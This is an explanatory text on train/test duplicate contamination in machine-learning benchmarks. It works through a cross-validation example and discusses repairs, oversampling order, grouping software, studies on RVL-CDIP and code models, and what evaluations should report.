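Deleting duplicates from the test set needs no retraining, but it can leave a small or unusual test set. Replacing them keeps the test set the same size if more data from the same source exists. The auditor then has to check every candidate against both the training and test data, and the new records may be harder than the old ones, as happened with the ciFAIR test sets.

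To weight the records, Allamanis divides each one's score by the number of records in its duplicate group, then divides the sum by the number of groups. The same weights can be used in the training loss, which keeps the small differences between near-duplicates without letting a file with many copies dominate. Those differences may make the model more robust.

Search engines need a variant of this, because one passage can appear many times in the collection they search. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025), a report on an annual evaluation of search systems, describes two ways to count a group of near-identical passages. The organisers can replace all of the group's passages in a system's results with a single representative, or they can copy a judge's single relevance label to every passage in the group. Using a representative is close to deleting the copies from the collection,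 but it can leave a list of 100 results with fewer than 100. Copying the label rewards a system for returning the same passage repeatedly.

### A worked example

Suppose a table of 10,000 rows contains 500 pairs of identical rows, and a researcher runs five-fold cross-validation on it. A random split puts the two rows of a pair into different folds about 80% of the time, so it divides about 400 pairs. Each of those 800 rows is tested while its copy is in the training data. The contamination rate c is therefore about 8%, or about 160 rows in each test fold of 2,000. If a model gets 20% of unseen rows wrong but recalls every copy, the duplicates inflate its measured accuracy by about 1.6 points.

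| Repair | Contamination rate | Training rows per fold | Rows scored over all folds | Rows lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 8,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| New random split | about 8% | 8,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Keep pairs in one fold | 0% | 8,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Delete training copies | 0% | 7,840 | 10,000 | 160 from each training set |
| Delete test copies | 0% | 8,000 | 9,200 | 800 from the test folds |
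| Replace test copies | 0% | 8,000 | 10,000, of which 800 are new | 800 old test rows |
| Weight each pair as one row | 4.2% | 8,000 | 10,000, counted as 9,500 | 0 |
| Keep one row per pair, then split | 0% | 7,600 | 9,500 | 500 |

Deleting the test copies distorts the evaluation more than the 8% loss suggests. Each row of a divided pair is a test row in one fold and has its copy in training, so both rows are deleted and the evaluation contains none of those 400 items. The 100 pairs whose rows fell in the same fold remain, and rows from pairs shrink from 10% of the scored rows to about 2%.

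With weighting alone, the 800 contaminated rows count as 400 out of 9,500, so c falls to 4.2% and the inflation to about 0.8 points. If the researcher also keeps each pair in one fold, c is zero and every distinct item counts once.

### Why a new random split does not help

Under a random split, the contamination rate c depends on the sizes of the duplicate groups and on the share of the data that goes to training. A new random seed changes neither. In the example, about 95% of random splits would have a contamination rate between 7.6% and 8.4%.

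In RVL-CDIP, the test and validation sets have almost the same share of pages with a copy in the training set. Larson and Leach concluded that users have to identify the duplicates first and then either remove them or put them in the same split as the pages they match. They recommend comparing these two shares in other benchmarks too, because it takes almost no extra work once the duplicate search is running. If the shares are similar, another random split will not help.

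Splitting by a natural unit, such as the project, patient or hospital, usually helps but may leave duplicates across the split, as it did when Allamanis kept each project's Java files together. Splitting by date has the same weakness, because a developer can paste an old file into a new project. The safest rule is to link records that share a natural unit or match as duplicates, then keep all records that are linked, directly or indirectly, in the same fold.

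### Oversampling inside the training folds

Oversampling creates copies on purpose, so the order of the steps matters:

1. Find the duplicate groups among the original records.
2. Split the groups into folds.
3. In each round, add copies or synthetic records to the training folds only.
4. Score the model on the untouched test fold.

The copies then stay out of the test fold, which keeps its natural class balance. If 50 of 1,000 records are rare, a test fold of 200 holds about 10 rare ones, as a sample of new data would.

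If a developer oversamples the training folds once and then splits them again to choose the model's settings, copies of the same record land on both sides of the inner split. The test fold still has no copies of training records, but tuning favours settings that let the model memorize records. The developer should therefore make the inner split first and then oversample only within each inner training set.

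Grouping can repair a split when plain copies were made before it, because each copy belongs to one original. It works badly for SMOTE, because each synthetic record would have to stay with both records it was made from, and those links could join most of the rare class into a single group. Redoing the oversampling after the split is simpler.

### Software that keeps groups together

The R package *bioLeak* builds these rules into a workflow for biomedical data. The user names the column that identifies a patient, batch or study, and the package puts all rows with the same value into one fold. It can also split by time or combine several rules. To keep duplicates in one fold, the user can store their group numbers in that column. The package then fits steps such as filling in missing values, scaling and feature selection on the training folds only, and can tune the model in inner folds that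 follow the same grouping. In Python, scikit-learn's GroupKFold and StratifiedGroupKFold also keep groups together, and StratifiedGroupKFold tries to preserve the class balance.

*bioLeak* can check a finished split for near-duplicates on opposite sides of it, but the result depends on the features and the threshold. In a case study, the package's developer combined 2,015 tumour samples from 14 ovarian-cancer studies and held out one study at a time. The check flagged 21,435 pairs of samples on opposite sides of the split as near-duplicates. The developer suggests that these are repeat measurements or the same patients in several studies. But about 21 matches per sample is implausibly many, so the threshold was probably loose enough to match different tumours with similar gene activity.

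The developer also argues that the duplicates did not inflate the score on held-out studies, because that split keeps repeats from one study together. This doesn't follow, because the check counted only pairs that crossed the split, and any real duplicates among them could have inflated the score.

The package can also compare a leaky analysis with a guarded one, but it reports a confidence interval and a significance test only if both use the same folds. Moving duplicates into one fold changes the folds, so comparing a random split with a grouped one gives only a point estimate. The researcher has to repeat both splits many times to judge the uncertainty of that estimate. The package also can't reconstruct which samples came from the same patient if nobody recorded it.

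### Should natural duplicates stay in the test set?

Allamanis recommends removing duplicates from evaluations of most code models, even models trained on the project where people will use them, because they will still process new code there.

The makers of JsNice, a service that suggests readable variable names for scrambled JavaScript, told Allamanis that the programs people submit often contain bundled copies of common libraries. Different programs use different versions of a library, so JsNice has to train and test on all the versions. Allamanis agreed, although his own test assumed that the code to be unscrambled was new.

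The disagreement is therefore about what users will submit. A developer can measure this by sampling real requests, applying the matching rule from the audit, and calculating the share r that has a copy in the training data. Replacing c with r in the earlier formula for the measured score then gives the score to expect in use.

Suppose a model gets 80% of unseen records and 100% of seen ones right. If 30% of requests repeat training records, users will see 86% accuracy. The model would score 81.6% on a benchmark where 8% of the records are also in the training data, and 80% on a benchmark without duplicates. Both scores are too low for this use. If no request repeats a training record, 80% is the right figure.

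By the same test, keeping the duplicates that happen to be in a benchmark is rarely right, even when deployment repeats records. JsNice scores higher when Allamanis's test set includes copies, and that score is closer to what a service that receives many bundled libraries would achieve. But it depends on the share of copies in that one collection of files, which may differ from the share in the service's requests.

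Before deployment there are no requests to sample, but if the records have dates, the developer can estimate r by training on the older ones and counting how many of the newer ones match. Otherwise, the developer can report the seen and unseen scores separately so that each user can apply their own r. If r is high, the product may not need a model for those records, since a lookup table could handle exact repeats.

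The repair also depends on how much copied code counts as a duplicate. Allamanis counted only whole files, because new code given to a tool that predicts variable types may reasonably contain a few pasted lines. Removing every test file that shares a few lines with a training file would make the test harder than actual use.

### When removal goes too far

RVL-CDIP has roughly equal numbers of test pages in its 16 categories. Deleting the pages that have a training copy reduces the test set from 40,000 pages to 25,923, but very unevenly. Specifications fall from 2,472 pages to 440, while file folders fall only from 2,527 to 2,477. File folders then count more than five times as much as specifications in a plain average over pages. Averaging the accuracies of the categories weights them equally, but the figure for specifications still rests on 440 pages that are probably unusual, because they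 follow no template that the search could match.

Larson and Leach checked whether the remaining pages were harder by scoring models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP. Removing the copied pages lowered the trained models' scores by 1.8 to 4.2 points. Scores for six models that had not trained on RVL-CDIP, most of which classified the page image, changed by between −0.6 and +1.4 points, so Larson and Leach attribute the trained models' loss to recall of the copied pages. But scores for four language models that read the page's text changed by between −2.6 and +0.3 points, so the remaining pages may be somewhat harder for models that rely on text.

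Deleting the copied pages also made the test set's labels worse, because pages without a training copy have wrong or doubtful labels more often than pages with one (13.1% against 9.4%). After Larson and Leach corrected the labels and retrained the models, the drop in performance shrank to between 0.9 and 3.1 points. Label errors had therefore caused part of what had looked like the effect of duplicates.

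A loose matching rule makes these problems worse, because the records it wrongly removes tend to be standard ones that resemble many others. Grouping avoids the problem in the test set because every record stays in the evaluation. An auditor who has to delete records should report how many were lost in each class and score, before and after the deletion, at least one model that never trained on the data.

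### Removing duplicates from the training data

*CleanML*, by Li and colleagues, examines only whether duplicates hurt a model, which is a separate question from whether they inflate its score. For each of four tables with duplicates, the researchers made 20 random 70/30 splits, trained one model on the original training data and another on the cleaned data, and scored both on the same cleaned test set. They also tested the effect of cleaning only the test data.

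Removing duplicates usually made no significant difference, and otherwise hurt more often than it helped. On a table of films, it helped in 8 of 28 comparisons and hurt in 14. On a table of restaurants, it never helped and hurt in 3. Removal still hurt in 3 of 8 comparisons, and helped in 1, when Li and colleagues used validation data to choose the best model and cleaning method. A neural network they trained on the uncleaned data did at least as well as the best cleaned model on all four tables. Removal might have done better if fewer records had been wrongly matched as duplicates.

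None of this shows that cross-split duplicates are harmless. Li and colleagues split each table before cleaning it, and apparently cleaned the two parts separately. If so, duplicate pairs with one row in each part would have remained, and both models could have recalled them. Any inflation would have been similar for both models and mostly cancelled out in the comparison.

Other evidence also suggests that removing duplicates from training data has small effects. In *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication* (2024), removing duplicates or near-duplicates changed the F1 score by at most 1.2 points on three collections of social-media posts for detecting offensive language. Most of the code models that Allamanis retrained without duplicates performed about the same or slightly better on new code.

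A developer can therefore treat repeated records within the training set as an ordinary modelling choice, and use clean validation data to test whether to keep them, delete them or reduce their weight. But if the test set has to stay fixed, the developer must remove training records that match a test record, even if the model becomes slightly worse.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a score on data that contained duplicates:

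- The matching rule, including the normalisation, the columns or features compared, the threshold, and the share of false matches in a sample judged by hand.
- The contamination rate for the test and validation sets, for each class, and at more than one threshold.
- The unit of counting. Copies in one training set covered 68% of the human ratings in the test set that Zhang and colleagues examined, but only 32% of its pairs of image and caption.
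- The scores on seen and unseen records, with the number of records in each group.
- The repair, the number of records lost, and the scores before and after it.
- The score of a lookup or nearest-neighbour baseline on both the original and the repaired split.
- Any pretraining data that may contain the test records.
- The duplicate groups, the fold assignments and the prediction for every test record.

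Allamanis recommends the baseline as a warning sign. If such a simple method comes close to much more elaborate models, the test set may contain copies, or similar records may really share labels, as in many easy tasks. If the baseline's score drops sharply when duplicate groups stay on the same side of the split, as the name lookup's did in the antioxidant benchmark, the score depended on copies.

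Baselines can also reveal leaks that no duplicate search would find. Larson and Leach trained a classifier on only the file names of the RVL-CDIP pages, and it correctly sorted 68.8% of the test pages into 16 categories. The file names contain numbers that lawyers stamped on the documents during the lawsuits, and the same numbers appear on most of the pages. Keeping duplicates on the same side of the split doesn't remove this leak.

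Zhang and colleagues propose stricter rules for comparing models. They rank only versions of trained models that have not seen the test samples, average three training runs, and test the differences between models on the same resampled images, correcting for the number of comparisons. Under these rules they ranked 33 methods for scoring image captions. A simple linear model on fixed features matched or beat three specialised models on each of the three most recent test sets, and general-purpose vision-language models with no training on the task came first.

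Publishing the individual predictions matters because duplicates often come to light years after a benchmark's release. Larson and Leach looked for the trained classifiers behind 34 papers that report results on RVL-CDIP. The original researchers had released classifiers for only five of the papers, and other people had uploaded classifiers for three more. For the other 26, anyone who wants a score on the repaired benchmark has to train the model again. A file with one prediction per test page would have been enough to recalculate the accuracy.
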